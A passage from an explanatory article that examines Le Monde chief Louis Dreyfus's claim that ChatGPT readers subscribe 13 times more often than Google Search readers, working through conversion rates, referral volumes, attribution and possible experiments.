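# The Le Monde chief's claim about ChatGPT, Google and newspaper subscribers

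## What did the head of Le Monde say?

Louis Dreyfus is the chief executive of the Le Monde group, which publishes the French daily newspaper Le Monde. On 10 November 2026 he spoke in Lisbon at Web Summit, an annual technology conference, about the effect of artificial intelligence on the news business. He called AI an "easy scapegoat" and said it was bringing Le Monde paying subscribers. He was more positive than the publishers in France and elsewhere who have complained that AI takes readers away from them. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions about the news directly, and Google places AI-written summaries above its search results, so people can learn what happened without opening an article.

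### The remarks in Lisbon

The Irish Times (2026), in *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership*, reported Dreyfus's remarks on the day he made them. According to the summary under the headline, Le Monde's chief "says ChatGPT has boosted subscriber count 13 times more than Google searches". Only "easy scapegoat" is presented as a direct quote from Dreyfus. The newspaper wrote "low readership" and the sentence about the subscriber count, and its one-line summary omits what Le Monde counted and over what period.

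Lusa, the Portuguese news agency, put out a longer account the same afternoon, which Comunidade Cultura e Arte published as *CEO do Le monde, Louis Dreyfus, afirma que tráfego encaminhado por IA* (2026). Dreyfus appeared on a panel titled "AI: your new news editor?" with Paul Bascobert, the president of Reuters, and Julie Pace, the executive editor of the Associated Press (AP). Reuters and the AP are news agencies, which sell much of their reporting to other organisations. *AP’s top editor discusses the future of news distribution* (2026), an AP press release about Pace's appearance that Editor and Publisher ran, mentions newspapers, broadcasters and AI platforms among the customers. Le Monde depends far more on individual readers who pay, so Dreyfus judged AI by the subscriptions it brings.

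In Lusa's account, traffic from AI agents produces 13 times more conversions into subscriptions for Le Monde than traffic from Google's search engine, 26 times more than traffic from Facebook, and 260 times more than traffic from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones. Executive Digest's *Web Summit* (2026), another Portuguese version of the story, opens with the same comparison with Google. Both outlets' headlines say that AI brings 13 times more traffic than Google, but nothing in Lusa's text supports that. "Conversions" most naturally refers to a rate, and White (2026) reads it that way in *Readers Arriving from ChatGPT Convert 13 Times Better*. The Irish Times summary instead suggests a total number of new subscribers.

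Lusa wrote of AI agents in general, while The Irish Times wrote of ChatGPT. Dreyfus probably meant ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal reported in *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* that he had already given the figures of 26 and 260 for ChatGPT alone that September, in an interview with the French trade magazine INfluencia.

In Lisbon, he said that Le Monde's readers are not satisfied with a summary and want the in-depth reporting behind it, so traffic from AI works as a shop window for subscriptions. He called this a fantastic opportunity to gain an additional flow of subscribers (Lusa quoted him in Portuguese, so his English may have differed a little). He argued that news companies have to find more and more resources for reporting and reach a wider public, and that AI agents now handle distribution. Publishers should therefore, he said, sign partnerships with the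 AI platforms to make sure that the platforms cite them, pay them and send them some traffic. He did not think that AI would end journalism.

OpenAI pays Le Monde to use its articles, so Dreyfus was recommending something his own company earns money from. The deal is one of three licensing agreements with AI companies that Tobin (2026) mentions in *How Le Monde is 'fiercely defending' journalism from bad bots*.

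Lusa's story doesn't use the word "scapegoat". In it, Dreyfus says that several forces are converging and that AI is undoubtedly one of them. This is milder than the Irish Times headline, and it leaves open how much of the loss of readers he would blame on AI. Strictly, a scapegoat takes the blame for what others have done, but people also use the word for someone who gets more than a fair share of the blame, and Dreyfus may well have meant it that way.

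### Le Monde as a business

The journalist Hubert Beuve-Méry founded Le Monde in 1944, when France barred the newspapers that had kept publishing under German occupation and new ones replaced them. Dreyfus recounts this history in Magazeum's *It's Le Monde's World and We're Just Living in It*, a 2025 interview. Dreyfus ran another French daily, Libération, before Le Monde. He then put together the plan with which three investors, Pierre Bergé, Xavier Niel and Matthieu Pigasse, took over Le Monde, and he has been the group's chief executive since 2010, according to the short biography in Les Rencontres Économiques' *Louis Dreyfus*. A foundation and the paper's employees now own Le Monde. Dreyfus considers this ownership an exception in the French press and one reason for the paper's success.

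Brooker (2026) reported in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* that the newspaper had 680,000 subscribers in April 2026, of whom 580,000 were digital. Paid circulation (copies and subscriptions sold) had grown by 3% in the year to January. Le Monde accounts for about half of its group's revenue, which was €310 million in 2024. The group also includes the culture magazine Télérama and the weeklies Courrier International and La Vie. Digital business made up 52% of the newspaper's own revenue and passed half in 2025.

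Dreyfus likes to compare what digital readers pay with what the journalism costs. Digital-only subscribers brought in €72 million in 2025, while the 570-person newsroom cost an estimated €81 million. Digital subscriptions covered about 89% of that cost, and Le Monde wants them to cover all of it by 2027. It now earns about €12 a month from the average digital subscriber, up from just above €10 two years earlier. At that rate, 580,000 subscribers would bring in roughly €84 million over a full year, so the target looks achievable even without much further growth, provided the average holds for all of them. Le Monde missed an earlier target of one million subscribers by the end of 2025, and the April figure was still 320,000 short.

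Le Monde gained 24,000 new subscribers in July 2026 and another 24,000 in August. Dreyfus told INfluencia that these were record months for the company. Search Engine Journal points out that he did not link these subscribers to any source of traffic, so the figures do not show how many came through ChatGPT. The figures also don't include a count of cancellations, so adding the 48,000 to the April total would probably overstate the current number of subscribers.

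Le Monde is far ahead of its competitors in France. In the Magazeum interview, Dreyfus put its paid circulation at the time at 550,000, against 300,000 for Le Figaro, its conservative rival. He also estimated that 70 of every 100 new digital subscribers in the country go to Le Monde, but he named no survey or audit behind that estimate.

His company also uses AI to translate articles for the English edition it launched in 2022. English-speaking journalists in Paris then correct and edit the translations. Dreyfus said Le Monde might not have started the English edition at all without AI. He came to Lisbon as the head of a growing newspaper that had gained from AI in several ways, so he had less reason than most publishers to look for someone to blame.

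### How an online reader becomes a subscriber

An online subscription usually begins with a visit to the newspaper's website or app. A visit that comes from a link in another service, such as Google or ChatGPT, is called a referral. Just before they click through to Le Monde, people are doing quite different things on different services.

Someone using Google Search types a query and gets a page of results. Google may place an AI Overview, a summary written by AI, above those results, and a person who finds the answer there may never click on anything. Google launched AI Overviews in France only in the summer of 2026, just a few months before Dreyfus spoke. Google Discover suggests articles to people on their phones without a query, and they scroll through the suggestions much as they would scroll through Facebook, where links to articles appear among other posts. ChatGPT users ask a question,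 read an answer and can then follow a link to an article on the subject.

Readers who open Le Monde's app arrive without using a search engine or chatbot. Dreyfus told INfluencia that the group's apps generated 36% of its total traffic in August 2026. He said search engines account for about half of all visits to major news websites, though Le Monde's own share may differ.

The visitor then reaches the paywall, which reserves some or all of a newspaper's articles for people who pay. Typically the site shows the beginning of an article and offers a subscription to anyone who wants to read the rest. Most visitors leave at this point, but a few subscribe.

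A source's conversion rate is the share of its visits that end in a paid subscription. For example, if a hypothetical service sent 10,000 visits and 20 of them ended in a subscription, its conversion rate would be 0.2%. Dreyfus only compared the rates for ChatGPT, Facebook and Discover with one another. He didn't give INfluencia the actual rates, as Search Engine Journal notes, or the number of referrals behind them.

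Readers can also take years to go from a first visit to a paid subscription. Le Monde produces journalism for Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram, and Dreyfus told Brooker that young people who discover the paper there move on to the app a few years later and subscribe. Other readers may get Le Monde in a bundle with the music service Spotify or the streaming service HBO Max, and may not have come to it through an article. Which service gets credit for subscribers like these depends partly on how subscriptions are recorded.

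### Subscribers and readership

Dreyfus makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that ChatGPT does much better than Google at bringing subscribers to Le Monde. Checking it would require the number of visits each service sends, the conversion rate for each, and some idea of how many of these readers would have subscribed anyway. The second claim is about why readership is low, and a single newspaper's subscription figures are of little help in judging it. That would require knowing how many visits news sites in general have lost to AI, and how many readers they have lost, or never had, for other reasons.

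Dreyfus could be right about his own subscribers and still be wrong about the industry. AI services might send Le Monde a few people who are ready to pay while keeping away far more who would have glanced at an article and seen an advertisement. A newspaper funded by subscriptions could perhaps accept that exchange, but a free site funded by advertising could not. Equally, a publisher might get no subscribers from ChatGPT and still have troubles that have little to do with AI, because its readers left before chatbots came into use.

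## Does ChatGPT bring Le Monde more subscribers than Google does?

ChatGPT probably doesn't bring Le Monde more subscribers than Google does. The 13 that Dreyfus gave in Lisbon almost certainly compares conversion rates. If he is right, a visit from ChatGPT is 13 times as likely to end in a subscription as a visit from Google Search. But Google sends news sites far more visits than ChatGPT does, so it can convert a much smaller share of them and still bring in more subscribers. Le Monde hasn't published its visits or sign-ups by source, so this answer relies on Dreyfus's wording, some arithmetic and other organisations' traffic data.

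### Two readings of the figure

The Irish Times reported that ChatGPT had "boosted subscriber count 13 times more than Google searches". Taken literally, this means that for every 100 people who subscribed after a Google search, 1,300 did so after using ChatGPT. Nine days later the trade newsletter What's New in Publishing ran the headline "ChatGPT Readers Convert 13x Better, Says Le Monde", which White passed on to subscribers of another newsletter. This headline means that 1,000 visits from ChatGPT produce 13 times as many subscribers as 1,000 visits from Google Search, but either service could be sending more visits.

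In the first sentence of Lusa's report, AI traffic generates 13 times more conversions into subscriptions than Google Search, which could refer to either a total or a rate. In the next sentence of the version that Comunidade Cultura e Arte published, Dreyfus adds that this traffic "also converts" better than traffic from Facebook and Google Discover, which is a statement about rates. The Irish Times version would be right only if he had given a total for Google Search and then switched to rates for the other two.

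He had also been talking about rates all year. In April he told Brooker that the same articles led to subscriptions 20 times as often on ChatGPT as on Facebook, and 50 times as often as on Discover. Search Engine Journal described his September figures, 26 for Facebook and 260 for Discover, as relative conversion rates and warned that they were not traffic numbers. The 13 is most likely a third result from the same calculation.

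His wording in Lisbon also supports this. He spoke of an "additional" flow of new subscribers, which would be an odd way to describe a source that had brought in 13 times as many subscribers as Google Search.

The Irish Times version would also mean that Google Search brought at most about 1,700, or 7%, of the 24,000 subscribers Le Monde gained in July, since ChatGPT would have brought 13 for each one from Search. That would be strange if search engines bring about half of a major news site's visits, as Dreyfus estimates.

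Lusa's "AI agents" and the Irish Times's "ChatGPT" refer to nearly the same traffic. ChatGPT sent 95% of the visits that websites received from AI assistants in August 2026, according to *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026).

Dreyfus gave very different figures for Google Search and Google Discover. His figures for Search, Discover and Facebook imply that a visit from Search is twice as likely to end in a subscription as a visit from Facebook, and 20 times as likely as a visit from Discover. If Discover sent Le Monde as many visits as Search did, Google's visits overall would convert at only about half of Search's rate. A ChatGPT visit would then be about 25 times as likely to end in a subscription as a Google visit, nearly double its advantage over Search alone. Yet Google's total number of subscribers would be 5% higher with Discover included.

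### From a rate to a number of subscribers

The number of subscribers from any source is a simple product:

subscribers from a source = visits from that source × its conversion rate

Dividing this equation for ChatGPT by the same equation for Google Search gives the comparison that the Irish Times summary appears to make:

ChatGPT's subscribers ÷ Google's subscribers = (ChatGPT's visits ÷ Google's visits) × conversion multiple

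Dreyfus has given only the last term, the multiple of 13.

In an invented example, Google Search sends a newspaper 400,000 visits in a month, and 0.1% of them end in a subscription, which makes 400 new subscribers. ChatGPT sends 10,000 visits with a conversion rate of 1.3%, 13 times Google's, and brings 130 subscribers. Google brings about three times as many subscribers, even though Dreyfus's statement would be true of this newspaper.

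With the multiple fixed at 13, the result depends entirely on how many visits ChatGPT sends:

| ChatGPT visits for every 40 from Google Search | ChatGPT subscribers for every 100 from Google Search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 65 |
| 3 | 98 |
| 4 | 130 |
| 40 | 1,300 |

ChatGPT and Google bring in the same number of subscribers when ChatGPT sends about one visit for every 13 from Google. ChatGPT brings in 13 times as many subscribers as Google only in the last row, where the two send equal numbers of visits.

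If ChatGPT sends one visit for every 40 from Google, it can bring in 13 times as many subscribers only if its conversion rate is 520 times Google's. In the invented example, ChatGPT would have to bring 5,200 subscribers from 10,000 visits, so more than half of the people who clicked on a link would have to subscribe. Because no conversion rate can exceed 100%, a multiple of 520 is impossible unless Google's rate is below about 0.19%. Google's rate could be that low, but ChatGPT's would still have to be far higher than a newspaper could reasonably expect from people who have just followed a link.

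A multiple of 13 still matters. In the example, ChatGPT supplies about 2% of the two services' combined visits but about a quarter of their combined subscribers. A publisher would be glad to have those 130 people, if most of them would not have subscribed anyway. An extra 1,000 visits from ChatGPT would also be worth as much to it as an extra 13,000 from Google Search. Dreyfus has good reason to want more traffic from ChatGPT, even if it brings him fewer subscribers than Google for now.

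### How the figures changed during 2026

Dreyfus has given at least four sets of figures in 2026. By June, his multiple against Facebook had risen from 20 to 70, and his multiple against Discover from 50 to 173.

| Month | ChatGPT's rate ÷ Facebook's | ChatGPT's rate ÷ Discover's | ChatGPT's rate ÷ Google Search's | Implied: Facebook's rate ÷ Discover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 20 | 50 | not given | 2.5 |
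| June | 70 | 173 | not given | 2.5 |
| September | 26 | 260 | not given | 10 |
| November | 26 | 260 | 13 | 10 |

The last column does not depend on ChatGPT's rate. If that rate is 20 times Facebook's and 50 times Discover's, then Facebook's rate must be 2.5 times Discover's.

Between April and June, both multiples grew about three and a half times. A rise in ChatGPT's conversion rate alone, with the other two rates unchanged, would be enough to explain this.

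The change from June to September is harder to explain. The multiple against Facebook fell by more than 60% while the multiple against Discover rose by half. A change in ChatGPT's conversion rate alone would have moved both by the same proportion. So either Facebook's conversion rate quadrupled relative to Discover's, or Le Monde changed what it was measuring.

It is quite possible that the method changed, because the wording varied. In April the comparison was between "the same stories" on each service, which would remove any difference caused by ChatGPT linking to different articles from the ones that do well on Facebook. In September Search Engine Journal wrote of visitors from ChatGPT, and in November Lusa wrote of traffic, but neither mentioned matching the articles.

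The conversion rate also depends on whether it counts visitors or visits. If a woman opens ten of Le Monde's articles from Facebook in a month and then subscribes, the rate is 100% per visitor but 10% per visit. If ChatGPT's users typically come once and Facebook's come often, counting visits gives ChatGPT a much higher multiple than counting visitors. A rate for July and August could also be quite different from one for a whole year, because Le Monde's record summer may have affected some sources more than others.

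Chance probably played some part too, because ChatGPT is a small source, and small counts vary more relative to their size. A count of independent events varies randomly by roughly its square root, which is about 4.5 (22%) for a count of 20 and about 45 (2%) for a count of 2,000.

Suppose that ChatGPT's true multiple against Facebook is 26, that Facebook's rate never changes and that ChatGPT brings an average of 20 subscribers a month. In about 19 months out of 20, ChatGPT would bring between 12 and 29 subscribers, so a multiple calculated from a single month could be anywhere from about 16 to about 38, even though readers' behaviour hadn't changed. With an average of 2,000 subscribers a month, the range would be only 25 to 27. The multiple would be very unlikely to go from 20 to 70 by chance unless there were very few sign-ups, perhaps 4 in one month and 14 in another.

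The number of visits can also change sharply. The search consultancy Previsible studied 6.7 million visits from AI chatbots to websites. What's New in Publishing reported that ChatGPT's referrals in that study fell from 448,000 to 213,000 in November 2025 and recovered the next month. If a newspaper had a similar drop, and most of the lost visits were from people who would never have paid, its sign-ups would hold steady and its conversion rate for ChatGPT would roughly double.

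The most recent figures also call for caution because they fit together suspiciously well. The 26 is exactly twice 13, and the 260 is exactly ten times 26. Rounded rates would produce this pattern. For example, rates of 2.6% for ChatGPT, 0.2% for Google Search, 0.1% for Facebook and 0.01% for Discover give exactly 13, 26 and 260. (Those rates are a guess, and others in the same proportions would fit equally well.) But if Discover's rate had been rounded to 0.01%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, and the multiple against Discover anywhere from about 170 to about 520. The 260 may mean little more than that Discover's visitors very rarely subscribe.

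Dreyfus doesn't seem to have published a figure for Google Search before November, so nobody outside the company can tell whether ChatGPT's conversion rate is typically 13 times Search's, as it was that month. The November figures imply that Search converted at twice Facebook's rate. If it did so all year, ChatGPT's rate would have been 10 times Search's in April and 35 times in June. With one ChatGPT visit for every 40 from Google, a multiple of 35 would mean ChatGPT brought in almost as many subscribers as Google. The June estimate is weak, since the ratio between Facebook's and Discover's rates did not hold steady, and the ratio between Search's and Facebook's may not have either. Google probably still brings in more subscribers than ChatGPT, but this is more certain for November than for every month of the year.

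### How many readers does ChatGPT send?

In June 2026 A Media Operator, a newsletter about the media business, described Le Monde's traffic from ChatGPT as "marginal". No public figure seems to support that description, but it fits with the unstable multiples, because a source that sends few visits will usually bring few subscribers.

Data from other websites help to put a rough number on "marginal". *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)*, from Microsoft's web analytics tool Clarity, reports that AI services account for less than 1% of traffic to publishers. If search engines bring half of a site's visits, Google Search, with more than 90% of the search engine market, would bring about 45% of all visits. ChatGPT would bring less than 1%, or at least 47 Google visits for each one from ChatGPT. If a ChatGPT visit is 13 times as likely to lead to a subscription, Google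 would still bring more than three and a half times as many subscribers.

Le Monde differs from the average news site in ways that would mostly help ChatGPT in this comparison. If search engines bring only half of the visits that remain after the apps' 36%, Google's share of the total drops to about 29%. ChatGPT would then need to send 2.2% of Le Monde's visits to bring in as many subscribers as Google, compared with about 3.5% if Google's share were 45%. Le Monde also has an agreement with OpenAI under which ChatGPT links to its articles, so it may well get more visits from ChatGPT than a typical publisher does.

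Previsible found that monthly visits from chatbots grew almost tenfold between November 2024 and May 2026, so the figure of less than 1% may be out of date. ChatGPT could overtake Google as a source of subscribers while still sending only a few percent of Le Monde's visits. But if it had already overtaken Google by June, it would be strange to call it "marginal".

OpenAI's claim about its search traffic seems to give a very different picture. A few days before Dreyfus spoke, Adam Fry, who is responsible for ChatGPT as a consumer product, said the chatbot's search volume was 20% of Google's. By comparison, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in court in 2023 that the company's search engine, Bing, had got stuck at about 3% of the market after more than ten years of work. If OpenAI's claim is right, ChatGPT has become a far larger rival to Google than Bing ever was.

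Nouira (2026) explained in *ChatGPT affirme déjà peser 20 % du volume de recherche de Google* that OpenAI counts a search whenever ChatGPT looks something up on the web to answer a question. Requests to define a word or explain something simple don't count. Fry gave neither the number of searches nor the source of the Google figure that OpenAI used. Nouira calculated that if Google handles 16 billion searches a day, a fifth would be about 3.2 billion, but stressed that this was an extrapolation. Eugene Levin, the president of the search data company Semrush, put Google's volume at a similar 15 billion in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* and considered ChatGPT still small by comparison. Ogouchi (2026), in *ChatGPT atteint déjà 20 % du volume de recherche de Google*, asked whether the two companies count searches in the same way.

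Even if the figure of one fifth is accurate, it counts questions, and a newspaper gains a visit only when somebody clicks. ChatGPT can use several articles to write an answer without sending anyone to them. A widely used chatbot can also send relatively few visitors. Google has announced a billion monthly users for its chatbot, Gemini, yet Loupia reports that fewer than three in every 100 visits from AI assistants came from Gemini in August.

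If ChatGPT handles one search for every five on Google, each of its searches would need to be about 38% as likely as a Google search to send somebody to Le Monde (5 divided by 13) for the two to bring in equal numbers of subscribers. Outside traffic figures suggest the likelihood is closer to 10%, since Google appears to handle five times as many searches but account for nearly 50 times as many visits. Both estimates assume that Le Monde's readers use the two services in the same proportions as everyone else, but most of them are probably in France, where the proportions may be different.

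### What Le Monde has not published

Neither Le Monde nor anyone who has interviewed Dreyfus appears to have published:

- the number of visits that ChatGPT, Google Search, Discover and Facebook each send to Le Monde
- the conversion rate for each of them, as opposed to the ratios between the rates
- the number of people who subscribed after coming from each service
- the period that each set of multiples covers
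- whether the rates are per visit or per visitor, and whether the comparison still uses the same articles on every service, as it did in April
- what counts as a subscription, for example whether a cheap trial does
- how Le Monde credits a reader who used several services before paying
- how many of the subscribers from each service later cancel

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Jean-Paul Dietsch heads ACPM, which certifies audience figures for the French press. He said this autumn that ACPM currently can't link visits to a particular Google feature. So even an independent audit of Le Monde's total traffic would not separate Search from Discover.

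The third item on the list would be enough to answer the question. Le Monde could publish how many new subscribers in, say, August came from ChatGPT and how many came from Google Search. It presumably has both numbers already, because it would have needed them to calculate the conversion rate for each service.

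## Why would readers coming from ChatGPT subscribe more often?

The most likely reason is that ChatGPT answers casual questions itself, so the few people who click through to a newspaper are unusually keen to read it. This would raise the share of visitors who subscribe without adding any subscribers. Some of these readers would probably have subscribed anyway, and no published experiment seems to show how many. Other publishers have also found that visitors from AI services subscribe more often than visitors from search engines, though mostly two to five times as often. The largest study of online shops found no such advantage.

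### Most people don't click

Someone who asks ChatGPT for the date of the next French election doesn't need to open a newspaper article. Le Monde loses a visit, but probably not a subscriber, because hardly anyone subscribes to a newspaper to learn a date. If the same person asks why a candidate's campaign is going badly, they may find the answer too thin and click on the link. ChatGPT therefore filters out casual readers, and a larger share of those who reach Le Monde will subscribe.

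In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked American households' web browsing on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded click on any of its links in those ten months, versus fewer than one in ten for Google.

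These click rates roughly limit how much filtering can explain. Suppose people bring the same 1,000 questions to each service. About 311 people click through from Google and 54 from ChatGPT. If none of the people ChatGPT filtered out would have subscribed, both services would bring the same number of subscribers, and ChatGPT's conversion rate per person would be 5.8 times Google's. For it to be 13 times Google's, only 24 people could click through from ChatGPT.

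News questions may well get that few clicks, since a short answer often covers them completely. But the ceiling would be lower if Le Monde counts visits rather than people, because people who clicked from ChatGPT seem to have followed several links each. Many ChatGPT sessions also don't involve looking anything up, which makes the two click rates hard to compare.

At best, filtering leaves the number of subscribers unchanged. If it also keeps away some people who would have paid, the conversion rate can rise while the total falls. Imagine a newspaper that gets 100,000 visits a month from search engines. Casual readers make 90,000 of these visits and subscribe on 0.05% of them, while keen readers make 10,000 and subscribe on 1%. AI answers then become common, and the newspaper loses 80% of the casual visits and 20% of the keen ones:

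| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Casual visits | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Keen visits | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Subscribers from casual visits | 45 | 9 |
| Subscribers from keen visits | 100 | 80 |
| Total new subscribers | 145 | 89 |
| Conversion rate | 0.15% | 0.34% |

The conversion rate more than doubles, yet the newspaper gains 39% fewer subscribers than before.

Something similar happened in 2025 at hundreds of websites that use Piano, a company that sells subscription software to publishers. Silberman reported in *Benchmark update* that their search traffic fell by 36% but subscription revenue from it fell by only 16%, so revenue per search visitor rose by 31%. Most of the lost visitors had been coming for a single page. People who view one page in a month still make up nearly half of the search audience but account for 0.3% of new subscription revenue. The publishers were still worse off,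 because they also lost some of the regular readers who subscribe most often.

If filtering explains most of Le Monde's multiple of 13, the multiple should now start to shrink, because Google's AI Overviews, still new in France, satisfy casual readers much as ChatGPT does. Google Search would then send Le Monde fewer readers, but a larger share of them would subscribe.

### Different users and different articles

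ChatGPT's users may be richer or better educated than Google's, or more used to paying for software. Someone who already pays OpenAI every month may not mind paying Le Monde €12 as well. If so, the same people should subscribe just as readily when they arrive from Google, and the multiple would disappear if Le Monde compared each person's visits from the two services. It would also shrink as ChatGPT's users came to resemble the general public.

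Richer customers should also spend more. Kaiser and Schulze's *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (2026) found no sign of this at 973 online shops. Orders from ChatGPT's visitors were about as large as those from search engines' visitors, and shrank during the year. However, ChatGPT's conversion rate overtook that of search engines at shops whose visitors were younger or more interested in technology, so comfort with chatbots may matter more than income.

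The value of visits from ads is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT's users simply spend more. Von Hoffman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* that visits from paid ads in ChatGPT brought in 89 cents each, compared with $2.45 for paid Google Search visits. People who click on ads may not be typical users, but if ChatGPT's audience were wealthy, those visits should have been valuable too.

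ChatGPT may also send people to different articles than Google does. Readers have to pay to finish a long piece of analysis, but not a free news story. This difference can't explain the multiples that Dreyfus gave Brooker in April, which were high even though they compared the same stories on each service. It may have contributed to the multiple of 13 if Le Monde didn't match the articles for that figure.

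The evidence from other sites is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that subscription sites received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while sites funded by advertising received a share 27.5 percentage points smaller. But Ulrike Langer, a journalist who writes a newsletter about AI in the media, cites data from the analytics company Similarweb showing that AI services mention open news sites more than paywalled ones.

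However, being mentioned often in AI answers doesn't always bring more visits. The New York Times has a paywall, is suing OpenAI and blocks the company from its site, yet it ranked first among news publishers for AI referrals, though only eighth for visibility in AI answers. Reuters ranked first for visibility and ninth for referrals. Perhaps people click most on the names of newspapers they already like or pay for.

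ChatGPT's links have also changed. Its referrals to websites rose 157% overnight on 7 May 2026, according to *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026). Many of the extra clicks went to companies' homepages. More clicks should bring more casual readers and so lower the conversion rate, yet Le Monde's multiples rose sharply between April and June. Perhaps people who click on a newspaper's name, rather than on one of its articles, are already interested in the newspaper. This is a guess, since Le Monde hasn't said which pages ChatGPT's users landed on.

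### Does a short extract make people want more?

Dreyfus thinks these readers subscribe more often because the extract an AI service shows is "quite small", as he told Brooker, and leaves them wanting the full story. This differs from filtering, which only removes people, because he believes the extract creates interest in readers who might never have looked for the article. If he is right, ChatGPT adds to the total number of subscribers.

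OpenAI could test this by showing some users an extract and others only a headline and a link. If Dreyfus is right, more people in the group that saw the extract would subscribe. If the extract only filters readers, fewer people in that group would click, and the number of subscribers would stay the same or fall.

That 5.4% click rate suggests that most people are satisfied with what they read in ChatGPT, although many of their sessions had nothing to do with news. Langer also cites data from the audience measurement company Chartbeat showing that news sites get more page views from AI services than any other kind of site, but the lowest engagement per article. Langer thinks readers come for a fact and leave once they have it. By contrast, Microsoft's analytics service found in *AI Visitors Show Stronger Intent Signals Than Traditional Channels* that visitors from AI services viewed fewer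 pages than other visitors but engaged more deeply and were less likely to give up early.

Visitors from ChatGPT could subscribe at a high rate even if their average engagement is low. If 1.3% of them subscribed, 987 out of every 1,000 would still leave without paying, and the average would mostly reflect those readers. Dreyfus's description may still be accurate for the 13 who subscribe.

### Who gets the credit for a subscription?

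A newspaper has to decide which source brought in each subscriber. The simplest method, last-click attribution, gives all the credit to the last link the reader followed before paying. Kaiser and Schulze call last-click figures the industry standard, so Le Monde may well use them.

Suppose a man who has read Le Monde's free articles for years has decided to subscribe before the presidential election. He asks ChatGPT about a candidate, clicks on a link to Le Monde, reaches the paywall and pays. Last-click attribution credits ChatGPT with the subscription, but he isn't an incremental subscriber, because he would have signed up without ChatGPT.

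The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a woman who has never read Le Monde sees it quoted in an answer from ChatGPT. The next day she types "Le Monde" into Google, clicks on the first result and subscribes. The subscription is credited to Google, although she would not have subscribed without ChatGPT.

In the invented example from earlier, last-click attribution credits Google with 400 of a newspaper's subscribers and ChatGPT with 130. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 130 are like the man in Lyon, and 30 of Google's 400 are like the woman. Then ChatGPT brought in 80 incremental subscribers (130 − 80 + 30). If instead 10 are like him and 100 are like her, the number is 220 (130 − 10 + 100), but the newspaper's records would be the same.

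Google's figure needs the same correction. People who search for "Le Monde subscription" have already decided to subscribe, and Google may send the paper many more of them than ChatGPT does. So a multiple based only on people who would not have subscribed otherwise could be higher or lower than 13.

Last-click attribution can miss many visits that follow an AI recommendation. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to 20 large retailers. After an assistant recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store in the next day showed no sign of coming from the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. Many of those visits would have happened anyway, but even among visits above each person's usual level, 81% showed no sign of the link. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch, which sells tools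 for improving how brands appear in AI answers and so benefits if retailers believe that AI has a large hidden influence. They also measured visits rather than purchases.

Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse* applied the same approach to news. When an assistant named a publisher that the user hadn't mentioned, the chance that the user visited that publisher by the next day rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 1 point for similar publishers that the answer didn't name. After conversations about the news, 1.1% of news visits came through an AI link and about three quarters were direct. But most people who visited a publisher after an assistant named it had been to its site before.

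This makes both kinds of mistake likely at Le Monde. ChatGPT probably prompts visits that aren't recorded as ChatGPT referrals, and many of the people it sends probably already read the paper.

The share of existing readers among a source's visitors can greatly affect its conversion rate. Nieman Lab (2022) reported Piano figures showing that 0.22% of anonymous visitors became subscribers, compared with 9.88% of those who had registered with an email address. A source that sends a larger share of registered readers will therefore have a higher conversion rate, even if using that source made nobody more likely to subscribe. Piano also found that the number of routes people take to a site is a better predictor of whether they will subscribe than any single route. Many subscribers have probably used Google, social media and the homepage before they pay, so crediting only one link is somewhat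 arbitrary.

To begin addressing this problem, the advertising industry's trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, published a scheme on 12 November 2026 that separates AI-assisted sales from those in which AI played no part. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*, quotes a marketing chief, Hila Gil-Dotan, who wants companies to measure "lift, not last click". In marketing, lift means additional sales, and measuring it properly takes an experiment.

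### An experiment to count incremental subscribers

OpenAI could randomly divide its French users into two groups. ChatGPT would work as usual for one group. For the other, it would answer the same questions from other sources, without naming Le Monde or linking to it. Le Monde would then count all the new subscribers in each group, regardless of which link they clicked last.

The man in Lyon would subscribe in either group, so he would not affect the comparison. The woman would subscribe only in the group where ChatGPT quoted Le Monde, and she would add to that group's total even though her last click was on Google. The difference between the two totals would be the number of subscribers Le Monde gains by appearing in ChatGPT.

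That number doesn't subtract the subscribers Le Monde loses because ChatGPT exists, so it isn't quite the number of incremental subscribers. Without ChatGPT, some of its users would search on Google, find Le Monde and subscribe. Counting them would take a third group of people who couldn't use ChatGPT for news at all. Le Monde could be better off appearing in ChatGPT than being left out, and still have fewer subscribers than if ChatGPT had never been invented.

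The experiment would have to be large. If half of July's 24,000 new subscribers had fallen into each group, chance would typically have made the groups differ by about 155 people (the square root of 24,000), so a difference of less than about 310 wouldn't be convincing. A one-month experiment could reliably detect the extra subscribers only if ChatGPT brought in at least 620 a month across the country, or 2.6% of the total. Running the experiment for four months would halve that threshold to 310 a month. Leaving out subscribers who never use ChatGPT would also help, because they add random variation and can't be affected by the links.

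OpenAI and Le Monde would also have to match ChatGPT accounts to subscriptions, which raises privacy problems. They could avoid this by switching the links off in some regions and using subscribers' addresses to compare subscriptions between regions. The result would be less precise, because regions differ in other ways.

Iannelli and Ai suggest a variant for shops, in which an assistant randomly chooses which of several suitable products to name. For news, ChatGPT could randomly choose between Le Monde and Le Figaro when both have covered a story. Such experiments are feasible. Scrunch mentions one in which Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from a random group of Google users and found that they clicked on more links.

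### What online shops found

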